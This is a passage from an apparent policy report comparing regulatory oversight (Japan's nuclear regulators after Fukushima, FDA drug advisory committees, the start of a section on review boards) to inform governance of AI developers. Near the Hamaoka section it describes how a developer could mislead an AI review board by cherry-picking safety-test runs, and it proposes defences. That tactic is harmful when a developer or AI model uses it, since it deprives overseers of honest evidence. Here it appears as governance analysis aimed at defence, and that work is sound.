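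The old regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), founded in 2001 as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The ministry's career officials usually changed posts every two or three years, so someone who inspected reactors one year could be working on energy policy the next. Few stayed long enough to know the plants as well as the utilities' engineers did. Some senior officials later took jobs in the industry. Toru Ishida, who ran the ministry's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, in January 2011.

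A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office wrote guidelines and checked NISA's reviews, but it could not give a utility orders.

Officials sometimes behaved more like the industry's partners than its overseers. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric told the ministry that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. The ministry gave TEPCO his name, and the public did not learn of the falsification until 2002. After the accident, the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to arrange favourable questions at a public meeting about its Hamaoka plant.

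### What the Diet commission found

The National Diet of Japan's inquiry, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, had ten members from outside government and the legal power to demand documents. It interviewed more than 1,100 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in July 2012, described the accident as "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

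The inquiry found that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission told the utilities they need not plan for a long station blackout because one was so unlikely. A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, which is what happened at Fukushima. The Commission then asked the utilities to write the justification for this advice. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get the papers because the Commission had not answered several requests.

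Tsunami warnings dated back to at least 2002, when a government earthquake panel said that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off that coast. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the effect at Fukushima. According to a TEPCO engineer's email that emerged in court years after the inquiry, the company resisted for about 40 minutes. NISA gave way. The inquiry found that by 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, against the 5.7 metres it had planned for. Its managers commissioned further study instead of building defences, and showed NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

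The utilities also influenced when rules took effect and what they required. After the Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA told the utilities to recheck their plants. TEPCO moved the deadline for its final report from 2009 to 2016, and it had not done the reinforcement needed at reactors 1 to 3 when the earthquake came. According to the inquiry, TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt operations and help opponents in court, so it used the utilities' trade federation to draw out negotiations. Precautions against severe accidents stayed voluntary until after the disaster.

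The resistance to new rules comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. NISA's duty was to protect the public, the rules came late or not at all, and the inquiry documented the utilities' motives and methods. The 2002 exchange about tsunamis fits the same pattern on a smaller scale. The blackout case is less clear because the Safety Commission asked the utilities to write the reasons for its policy. The utilities clearly had great influence over that policy, but the request alone does not prove that they had pressed for the policy.

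Other failures look more like weak expertise or poor organisation. After the attacks of September 2001, the American regulator ordered plants to prepare for explosions and fires that could disable large areas of a site. NISA knew of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO, although the inquiry thought they might have prevented the accident. The utilities could not have lobbied NISA to withhold measures they had never heard of. The inquiry linked the two kinds of failure, because it thought the regulators' inferior expertise had helped the utilities gain the upper hand.

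Kurokawa's preface to the English edition also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience", in terms absent from the official Japanese version. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. The documents are much better evidence than the preface.

People still disagree about whether a firmer regulator would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state owed residents no damages, because a seawall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was much larger. The dissenting judge thought that the regulator could also have required watertight doors and equipment rooms.

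### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), opened in September 2012. Its founding act attaches it to the Ministry of the Environment but gives its chairman and four commissioners the right to exercise their authority independently (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012, English text). The prime minister appoints them to five-year terms with the consent of both Houses of the Diet, and they may be reappointed.

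NRA commissioners have stronger tenure protection than members of the American commission. The prime minister must dismiss a member who goes bankrupt, receives a prison sentence or takes a job with a nuclear operator. Otherwise, the prime minister can dismiss a member only for incapacity, breach of duty or conduct unbecoming a commissioner, and must first hear the NRA's opinion and obtain the consent of both Houses. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the American commission on his own, which a Japanese prime minister could not lawfully do to an NRA commissioner.

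The act bars current employees and officers of nuclear operators and of their associations from membership, but not former ones, so the government adopted selection rules in July 2012. The rules excluded anyone who had worked for a nuclear operator or group in the previous three years, or received more than a set amount from any one operator, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*. These rules were not statutory. In 2014 a new government nominated Satoru Tanaka, a professor who had sat on the board of an industry association until 2012, and the environment minister said that it had not applied its predecessor's rules. Both Houses approved Tanaka, who joined along with the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, according to World Nuclear News' *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator*. One of the two members they replaced was Kunihiko Shimazaki,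 the seismologist who had led the earthquake reviews.

Serving NRA members may not hold office in a political party, and they need the prime minister's permission for paid outside work. The NRA must also publish its internal rules on research donations from operators. Its panel of part-time reactor experts examines only what the NRA tells it to. The American safeguards committee is now moving towards roughly the same position.

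A supplementary provision, known in Japan as the no-return rule, forbids transfers from the NRA's secretariat to government bodies that promote nuclear power. For the first five years it allowed exceptions in compelling cases. The aim was to stop officials from regulating an industry while hoping for a promotion from the ministry that supported it. The rule does not limit recruitment from those bodies, and most of the original staff came from NISA. In 2022 officials who had started at the industry ministry held the secretariat's top three posts for the first time. The rule may have made them less dependent on their old ministry, but it did not change their background, which Kwak's work on shared outlooks suggests also matters.

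### Restarts, refusals and the courts

Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30% of its electricity before the accident, and all of them had stopped within 14 months of it. In July 2013 the NRA issued new standards, which an amended reactor law allowed it to apply to existing plants. Owners had to show that their reactors met the standards before restarting them, whereas the American commission must usually justify the cost of a new requirement.

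The NRA at first expected a review to take about six months. Sendai 1, the first reactor to pass, needed 14 months for its main approval and restarted in August 2015. Tomari 3 in Hokkaido applied in the same month as Sendai and waited twelve years, largely because of questions about faults, earthquakes and tsunamis. By September 2026, 15 reactors had restarted and 17 were at some stage of review, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Utilities and politicians in the governing party have complained about the delays for years. Applicants caused some of the delay by submitting incomplete or unreliable geological evidence.

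The clearest example is Tsuruga 2, the first reactor the NRA refused. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power, applied in 2015. In 2020 the NRA discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples without saying so, and it later suspended the review twice. It rejected the application in November 2024 because the company could not rule out that an active fault ran beneath the reactor. The burden of proof stayed on the owner, unlike at Davis-Besse, where it had shifted to the regulator. The refusal is also strong evidence that the NRA is not just NISA under another name, because it left a company that runs only nuclear plants without a working reactor.

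The NRA was also strict with TEPCO. It approved reactors 6 and 7 at the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2017, but from 2021 to 2023 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures. Reactor 6 restarted in early 2026. In November TEPCO postponed a second restart there after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

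Courts have sometimes been stricter than the NRA. In 2016 the Otsu District Court stopped a reactor at Takahama that had already restarted, and in 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3 because of the risk from a volcano. Later rulings lifted both orders. The Osaka District Court went further in 2020 and cancelled the NRA's approval of two reactors at Ohi, ruling that the NRA had not properly considered how far real earthquakes can exceed the average that a formula predicts. The government appealed, and the reactors kept running.

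In 2021 the Mito District Court blocked the Tokai 2 reactor because evacuation plans were inadequate. The NRA does not approve such plans as part of its review, and opponents of nuclear power consider this one of the largest gaps in the system. The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said in 2014 that the agency had judged whether the Sendai plant met the standards and that he would not call the plant safe.

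Expertise has been a persistent problem for the NRA. It absorbed a government technical organisation in 2014, which roughly doubled its staff to about 1,000, but reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency advised it in 2016 to attract more experienced people and improve their training. They also asked for legal changes to make inspections more effective. Experienced nuclear engineers are hard to find outside the industry, and the no-return rule makes working at the NRA less attractive to officials who want a varied career.

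### Pressure to loosen the rules

The government still wants more nuclear power. In June 2026 the industry ministry proposed replacing 11 to 14 old reactors by the 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026). The NRA's independence does not prevent the government from changing the laws it operates under, as happened with the limit on reactors' age.

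Since 2012 the law had normally allowed reactors to run for 40 years, with one extension of up to 20. In 2022 the government decided to stop counting certain periods of shutdown toward the limit. NRA staff met industry ministry officials about the change at least seven times before the commissioners took it up in public, and a citizens' group revealed the meetings that December. The commissioners approved new rules on ageing reactors in February 2023 by four votes to one, with Ishiwatari opposed because he saw no new scientific finding or safety reason for the change. The Diet then moved the age limit into a law that the industry ministry administers. Elected politicians made this change openly, so it is hard to call it capture, but a review board could lose control of an AI constraint in the same way.

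The NRA's record on protection against terrorism is more mixed. The 2013 standards required each plant to build a separate facility from which operators could cool the reactor after an attack, such as a deliberate plane crash. According to the industry group JAIF, owners at first had five years from the start of the new standards, but in 2016 the NRA changed the starting point to its approval of each plant's construction plan. The utilities asked for more time in 2019, and the NRA refused, a decision that The Japan Times (2019) supported in an editorial. Sendai 1 had to shut down for several months in 2020 until its facility was ready.

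In August 2026 the NRA decided to count the five years from the start of commercial operation instead. Bernama (2026) reports that this saved the Onagawa 2 reactor from a shutdown in December. For Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the deadline moved from September 2029 to April 2031. The change did not help reactors that had already missed their deadlines, and Jiji Press' *Japan eases rule on n-plant antiterror facility deadline* notes that they cannot run until they have the antiterrorism facilities.

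The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, argued that a rule doesn't work if nobody can meet it. Only one of the 12 reactors with completed facilities had met its deadline. Members of the public replied that owners should finish the facilities before operating at all, and accused the NRA of giving in to the power companies. Sendai 1 weakens Yamanaka's argument, because the NRA enforced the deadline there and the owner then finished the work. Still, the case does not meet the test for capture. The utilities wanted this kind of relief and eventually got it, but nobody has shown that their pressure, rather than ten years of late construction, changed the NRA's mind.

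### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The NRA's most serious known failure concerns the Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu Electric applied to restart two reactors there in 2014 and 2015. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face, and it told the NRA that it would generate 20 simulated earthquakes under different conditions and use the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that employees instead picked the simulation they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they selected from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases nearly 30,000.

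In 2023 the NRA called the resulting estimate "generally appropriate". Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports that the NRA learned of the fraud only in February 2025, through the whistleblowing system in the reactor law. The NRA investigated and suspended the review after the company admitted the fabrication that December, according to Newsday. This was a better response than the ministry's in 2000, though WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear group, points out that the public heard nothing until January 2026.

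A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices. It found that the falsification began in 2012 or earlier and that senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that in November the company submitted a reform plan and announced action against seven former executives.

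Chubu deceived the NRA, which deferred to the company, but there is no public evidence so far that Chubu had influenced the NRA's aims. The commissioners had secure seats, binding authority and about 1,000 staff, but the reviewers still accepted a selection that the applicant had made. An AI developer could mislead a board in the same way by running a safety test hundreds of times and submitting the 20 most convenient results. A board could guard against this by requiring the developer to register its method in advance and submit every run, and by repeating some of the tests itself.

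The NRA has not yet announced a penalty. Its secretariat has placed the fraud in the most serious of four categories, according to Japanese media reports cited in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026). A decision should come before the end of the year.

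## Drug advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. When a decision is difficult, it can consult one of about 30 advisory committees, whose members are mostly outside doctors, scientists and statisticians. The committees discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The FDA may reject their advice, but it has followed most of their votes. Both the votes and the FDA's decisions are public, so researchers have compared hundreds of votes with the decisions that followed.

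### From application to vote

The FDA decides whether a committee meets. Its staff choose the topic and the expertise they need, and they mostly call meetings about important new types of drug or unusually hard decisions. Since 2007 the law has required the FDA either to refer any drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to explain in its decision letter why it did not.

*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how members get their seats. The FDA normally invites nominations from the public and makes the appointments, though the health secretary can also appoint members directly. Terms last up to four years, and the FDA pays members for their time and travel. The secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove a member only for good cause. This protects members' tenure only weakly, because good cause includes bias that interferes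 with objective advice, and the official seeking the removal decides whether such bias exists.

The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting seats, including one for a consumer representative. Each may also have a nonvoting industry representative. The FDA can add temporary voting members for a single meeting, which lets it bring in specialists but also change a committee's balance from one drug to the next. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (2024) that little was known about these members' role.

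Before each meeting, members list their relevant investments, grants, consulting work and other ties on a confidential form, along with the financial interests of their spouses and dependent children. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on these forms and do not check other sources, which they regard as unreliable or not directly relevant. A member with a financial conflict must stay away unless the FDA grants a waiver. It can grant one if the interest is too small to affect the member's judgement, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. In January 2025, for example, it let a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms help review an injection for leg pain.

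The FDA must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, along with the size of the financial interest and the reasons for allowing it. It grants a separate, confidential permission to members who have no disqualifying financial interest but have a relationship that might make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. It granted 123 of these permissions between fiscal years 2018 and 2024.

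Waivers are uncommon. GAO listed 107 meetings of 17 drug committees between June 2018 and September 2024, leaving out the opioid meetings. The FDA sent 2,566 invitations to members, who missed meetings because of conflicts 123 times and received 51 waivers. Nearly half of the waivers went to the committee on cancer drugs. GAO's main complaint was that outsiders cannot tell how the FDA makes these decisions. The FDA withdrew its public guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance.

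Members then receive two briefing documents on the evidence, one from the company and one from the FDA's reviewers. The FDA normally publishes both at least two business days before the meeting. Members have no staff to reanalyse the trial data, so they depend heavily on what the documents include.

At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their analyses and answer questions. An open hearing follows, usually lasting at least an hour, where anyone may speak, including patients and doctors. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose financial interests but does not require it. GAO counted 137 such presentations at 17 opioid meetings, and in 28 of them the speaker did not say whether they had any financial interests. Companies sometimes pay for speakers to attend. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes a hearing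 on flibanserin, Sprout Pharmaceuticals' drug for low sexual desire in women, where many supporters had received money from Sprout or represented groups in a coalition campaigning for such drugs.

The FDA also writes the question the committee votes on. It may ask whether a drug should be approved, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, or only whether one trial provides convincing evidence. Members vote simultaneously so that nobody can follow the others, then explain their votes aloud. The FDA then makes the decision. It must record its reasons but does not have to persuade the committee or consult it again.

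### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes with FDA decisions for 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of cases. In three-quarters of those, it was stricter than the committee, for example by rejecting a product the committee supported.

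Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at drugs. They found 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and could compare 298 votes with the FDA's eventual decisions. The FDA followed 88% of those votes. But when it disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than the committee, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

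The explanation is mostly timing. Daval and colleagues checked the outcome of votes on new drugs twice:

| FDA decision on a new drug | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year there were 30 disagreements, and in 22 of them (73%) the FDA had not approved a drug that the committee supported. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same share, 75%, with a one-year limit. By November 2022 the FDA had approved most of those drugs, along with many that the committee had voted against. The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.

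The FDA seldom overrules a no vote quickly. Among drugs that were eventually approved, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a no vote and 74 days after a yes vote. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA rejected the committee's advice. Even so, the FDA rarely asked the committee to look at the new evidence. Committees revisited an earlier question at only eight of the 325 meetings with a vote on a regulatory question. At six of these, including the one on flibanserin, the vote changed from no to yes. The FDA later approved all eight drugs.

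A high rate of agreement does not prove that committees change decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that members may instead correctly predict what the FDA already intends to do, or that the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from real persuasion with the data, and would need a record of what FDA officials thought before each meeting.

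The FDA also consulted the committees less often. According to FAS's *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, committees had reviewed 55% of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2010 but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. The FDA could therefore follow nearly every committee vote and still make most of its decisions without one. Meetings of the drug committees fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest that the cost of preparing for meetings, greater use of other advice and the pandemic may all have contributed. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets the decline as a sign that the FDA chooses strategically when to ask for advice. That is plausible, but the number of meetings alone isn't enough to establish the FDA's motive.

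### Why the FDA departs from advice

FDA officials say they care more about members' reasons than about vote totals. Peter Stein, who then ran the office that reviews new drugs, described voting largely as a way to find out what members think, according to Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform*. Robert Califf, commissioner under President Biden, once suggested that committees might do better to discuss products without voting.

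The heart disease drug patisiran shows why the reasons behind a committee's vote matter. In September 2023 a committee voted 9 to 3 that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, but several members who voted yes doubted that patients would notice much benefit. The FDA rejected the application the next month because the company, Alnylam, had not shown that the effect was clinically meaningful. Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* cites the case as a classic disagreement between the FDA and its advisers, though the FDA had arguably listened closely to their doubts.

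Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, which fits this account. It was also more common for safety actions, such as adding a warning, than for approvals. They found no association between disagreement and media coverage, statements by public speakers or members' conflicts of interest.

The FDA also has information that a committee usually does not consider. For example, its inspectors may find problems at the factory, and it may reject a drug for that reason after a favourable vote. New trial results can also arrive after the meeting. These are good reasons to let the FDA depart from a vote, but also to tell the committee what has changed.

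### Financial ties and votes

The most detailed evidence on conflicts of interest comes from Pham-Kanter (2014), who compared the votes and disclosed financial interests of 1,379 members of drug committees. The study covers 15 years and almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings, according to the journal's publisher (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2016). Members whose only tie was to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

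One possible reason is that a specialist who works for several rival firms has less to lose by disappointing any one of them. But the study compares different people, so it cannot show that a tie changed anyone's vote; companies may hire specialists who already believe in their approach. The study also depends on what members disclosed. A vote in a company's favour may still be correct.

Another difficulty is that the people with industry ties may also know the most. *Experts and Financial Ties*, a paper that economists presented at a conference in 2016, uses a model of voting to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias. Separating the two is useful for anyone writing conflict rules, because excluding a slightly biased expert can make a committee worse if the replacement understands less.

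Individual bias may also have little effect on the committee's majority, according to research reported in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015). This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, since one or two biased votes cannot reverse a lopsided outcome. They could still decide a close vote, and members can influence the discussion without changing the vote count.

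Financial ties can also begin after a member votes. In a 2018 investigation for *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller used a federal database to trace payments to 107 doctors who had served on committees that reviewed 28 drugs the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Forty of the doctors later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Twenty-six of those 40 received more than $100,000, and seven of the 26 received more than $1 million.

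The FDA's disclosure form covers existing interests and some that are under negotiation, so it would miss most of this money. Piller showed that the rules let a company reward a helpful adviser. His evidence does not establish that any company did so, because leading specialists attract industry money whether or not they have served on a committee. A stronger test would compare members who voted yes with those who voted no, or with similar doctors who never served. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors would close part of this gap in the rules.

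Patient and consumer representatives on the committees can have indirect ties to industry that a list of members' personal investments would not show. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked whether these representatives were active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. At some meetings more than half of them were, according to *Study*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

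### Aducanumab, 2020–2024

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials with identical designs because an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed. When the company added data that arrived after the analysis cut-off, one trial, 302, appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial, 301, still showed no benefit.

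Biogen applied for approval in 2020, and the committee on nervous system drugs met that November. Its 11 voting members answered four questions, shortened here:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trial 302, viewed without regard to trial 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
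| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat trial 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In its first question, the FDA asked members to ignore the failed trial, and some objected. The briefing document was also unusual because FDA staff and Biogen had written it together. It largely made the case for the drug, although an FDA statistician strongly disagreed in an attached review.

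The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through a different route, accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a biological marker in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA argued that the removal of amyloid met this standard, that the clinical results left some uncertainty and that patients badly needed treatments. The committee had never voted on this argument. In November 2020, an FDA official had told members that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit.

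Three committee members resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation. Knopman had not taken part in the November meeting because he had worked on a trial of the drug. Kesselheim called the approval probably the worst in recent American history. He is also one of Daval's co-authors and not a neutral observer of the FDA, but their study uses public records that others can check.

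In December 2022, two committees of the House of Representatives published a staff report on the approval. They found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and another 66 calls and exchanges that the FDA had not properly recorded. They criticised the joint briefing document for not representing disagreement within the agency. They also found that the FDA had reviewed the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval about three weeks after an unfavourable meeting of its own senior experts. The FDA replied that its job requires frequent contact with companies and that its internal review had found the contacts appropriate.

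By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is a serious but incomplete case for capture. Biogen clearly sought to influence the decision, and the FDA moved towards what Biogen wanted. But patient groups wanted the drug too, and some FDA scientists appear to have believed in it. Their view of amyloid later gained some support when lecanemab, another antibody that removes it, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. In 2023 a committee voted unanimously that the trial had confirmed lecanemab's benefit. Those results do not establish that aducanumab works, and Biogen never finished the further trial that the FDA required.

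The committee's advice had some effect even though the FDA rejected it. Critics could cite the public record of its vote, several large hospitals declined to offer aducanumab, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for it only for patients in clinical trials. Sales were tiny. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop developing and selling the drug. The company said that it wanted to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

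### Fewer meetings and hand-picked panels, 2025–2026

Marty Makary became FDA commissioner in spring 2025. His first change to the committees, announced in April, was to bar industry employees from serving as members wherever the law allowed their exclusion. The effect on the committees' independence was more limited than it seemed, because the law requires an industry representative on drug committees and these representatives generally could not vote anyway.

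The same month, the health department dismissed most of the staff who knew how to organise committee meetings, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). The FDA held 14 meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the agency went against three of seven committee recommendations that year, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven recommendations are too few to establish a trend. Two of the three decisions were approvals after a no vote, and the third was a rejection after a yes vote.

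In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop holding advisory committee meetings about individual drugs, KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports. "I don't think they're needed," he said. He considered them a lot of work for companies and the FDA, and redundant now that the agency was publishing its letters rejecting drugs. Committees would still discuss general questions, such as which results a trial of a muscular dystrophy drug should measure.

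Part of this proposal makes sense, because advice on what a trial should measure can apply to many companies' drugs, and experts can give it before anyone has a product to defend. The argument about rejection letters is much weaker. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, while the agency seeks a committee's advice before deciding.

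Makary also convened what the FDA calls expert panels, including five in 2025. Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, describes how they differ from advisory committees. Panellists attend once, give short individual presentations and do not vote or answer questions from the FDA. The agency does not screen them for conflicts of interest beforehand. At a panel on hormone therapy for menopause in July 2025, speakers gave their own opinions one after another. That November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the drugs' most prominent warnings, and Makary said the change was based on the panel.

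Daval and Kesselheim argue that the FDA seems to have chosen many panellists for views it already shared, and that it is therefore asking for advice after making up its mind. They also think the panels may break the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that requires public notice, open meetings and published documents. However, a 1993 appeal court decision applies the act only to groups that give advice collectively. On its website, the FDA describes panellists as offering their own recommendations, perhaps to keep the panels outside the act. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, agrees that the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone with enough at stake will sue.

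In March 2026, the FDA was still defending its retreat from ordinary committees. A senior official, speaking anonymously to reporters, called the committees costly and slow and complained that members did not prepare. Lawrence, citing three agency officials, also reports that the White House now had to approve new members. Career staff had previously approved them.

On 30 April the FDA held its first committee meeting since July 2025, on two AstraZeneca cancer drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. Makary resigned in May, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of committees. In July the agency sent two treatments it had previously rejected to its committee on cell and gene therapies. That committee had only four standing members at the time, and the FDA could wait until two days before the meetings to name the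 rest, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*.

Holding more meetings did not necessarily make the advice more independent. Also in July, a committee considered whether pharmacies that mix medicines for individual patients should be allowed to use certain peptides, small protein-like molecules that wellness influencers promote. The FDA had restricted them three years earlier over safety concerns, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favoured wider access. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported on the choice of members before the meeting, and BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026) counted seven members with ties to peptide businesses. FDA staff raised concerns internally, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

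*FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the committee narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantial evidence that they are safe or effective. The votes were close enough that a few appointments could have decided the result, though the totals alone do not establish that they did. Kennedy had already replaced the vaccine advisers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

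On 30 September the FDA announced a nationwide search for new voting members and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner took over as acting commissioner. No law requires Brenner to keep the policy on single-product meetings. Daval and Kesselheim argue that the FDA must convene drug committees regularly and at appropriate intervals, but a commissioner could still choose which drugs the committees review.

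### Control over the agenda and the question

The FDA can weaken a committee without rejecting its advice, either by not calling a meeting, as with most new drugs, or by canceling one. Sydnexis, which developed eye drops for short-sighted children, told Lawrence that the FDA asked it in July 2025 to prepare for a committee meeting, then dropped the plan in August after the company had spent millions preparing. The agency rejected the drug in October and later decided to hold a meeting after all.

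Agreement rates are also a limited measure of the committees' influence because the FDA chooses which decisions to bring to them. If it stopped consulting committees whenever it expected a no vote, its record of following their advice would improve.

The wording of a question can also limit the advice. Daval and colleagues describe votes on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, in which the FDA asked whether approval should wait for the results of clinical trials. Both committees said that it should, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived. The votes did not show whether members would have supported approval with a warning or for a smaller group of patients. With aducanumab, the FDA asked its committee about one justification for approval and then approved the drug on another.

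Yes-or-no votes create problems even when the question is fair. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, a study of transcripts from 2008 to 2022, looked at how often cancer specialists called these votes difficult and why. A member who would approve a drug only with strict conditions can't include those conditions in the vote. Members can explain them afterwards, but news reports and studies of agreement mostly use the vote totals.

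The same weaknesses would matter for an AI review board. Suppose the developer in the earlier virology example asks its board whether the scheme for verifying laboratories works. The board could honestly say yes without considering whether the model should answer dangerous questions about viruses. If the developer then extended access to individual researchers, it could cite the board's approval for a change the board had not seen.

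A better rule would require the developer to refer every proposal to loosen a constraint to the board, and to refer it again if its terms or justification changed. It would also let the board rewrite the question it is asked and choose any temporary members itself. These powers would slow some decisions, and the FDA's complaints about cost have some basis, since companies can spend millions preparing for one meeting. Requiring referral only for significant loosening would limit the cost, but someone other than the developer would have to decide what counts as significant.

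## Institutional review boards for research on people

American researchers who run experiments on people already work under a rule of this kind. Before they start or change a study, they need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that judges whether the study treats its participants safely and fairly. Most boards belong to the university or hospital that does the research, but outside boards, many of them run for profit, now review about half of American drug studies.

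Congress first required institutional review boards in 1974, after journalists exposed the Tuskegee study. The US Public Health Service had spent decades recording the course of syphilis in hundreds of Black men and did not offer them penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies adopted shared regulations called the Common Rule, which they revised in 2017. It covers research that those agencies conduct or fund. The FDA has similar rules for studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Federal law may not require a board for private research outside both sets of rules.

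### A local board with binding authority

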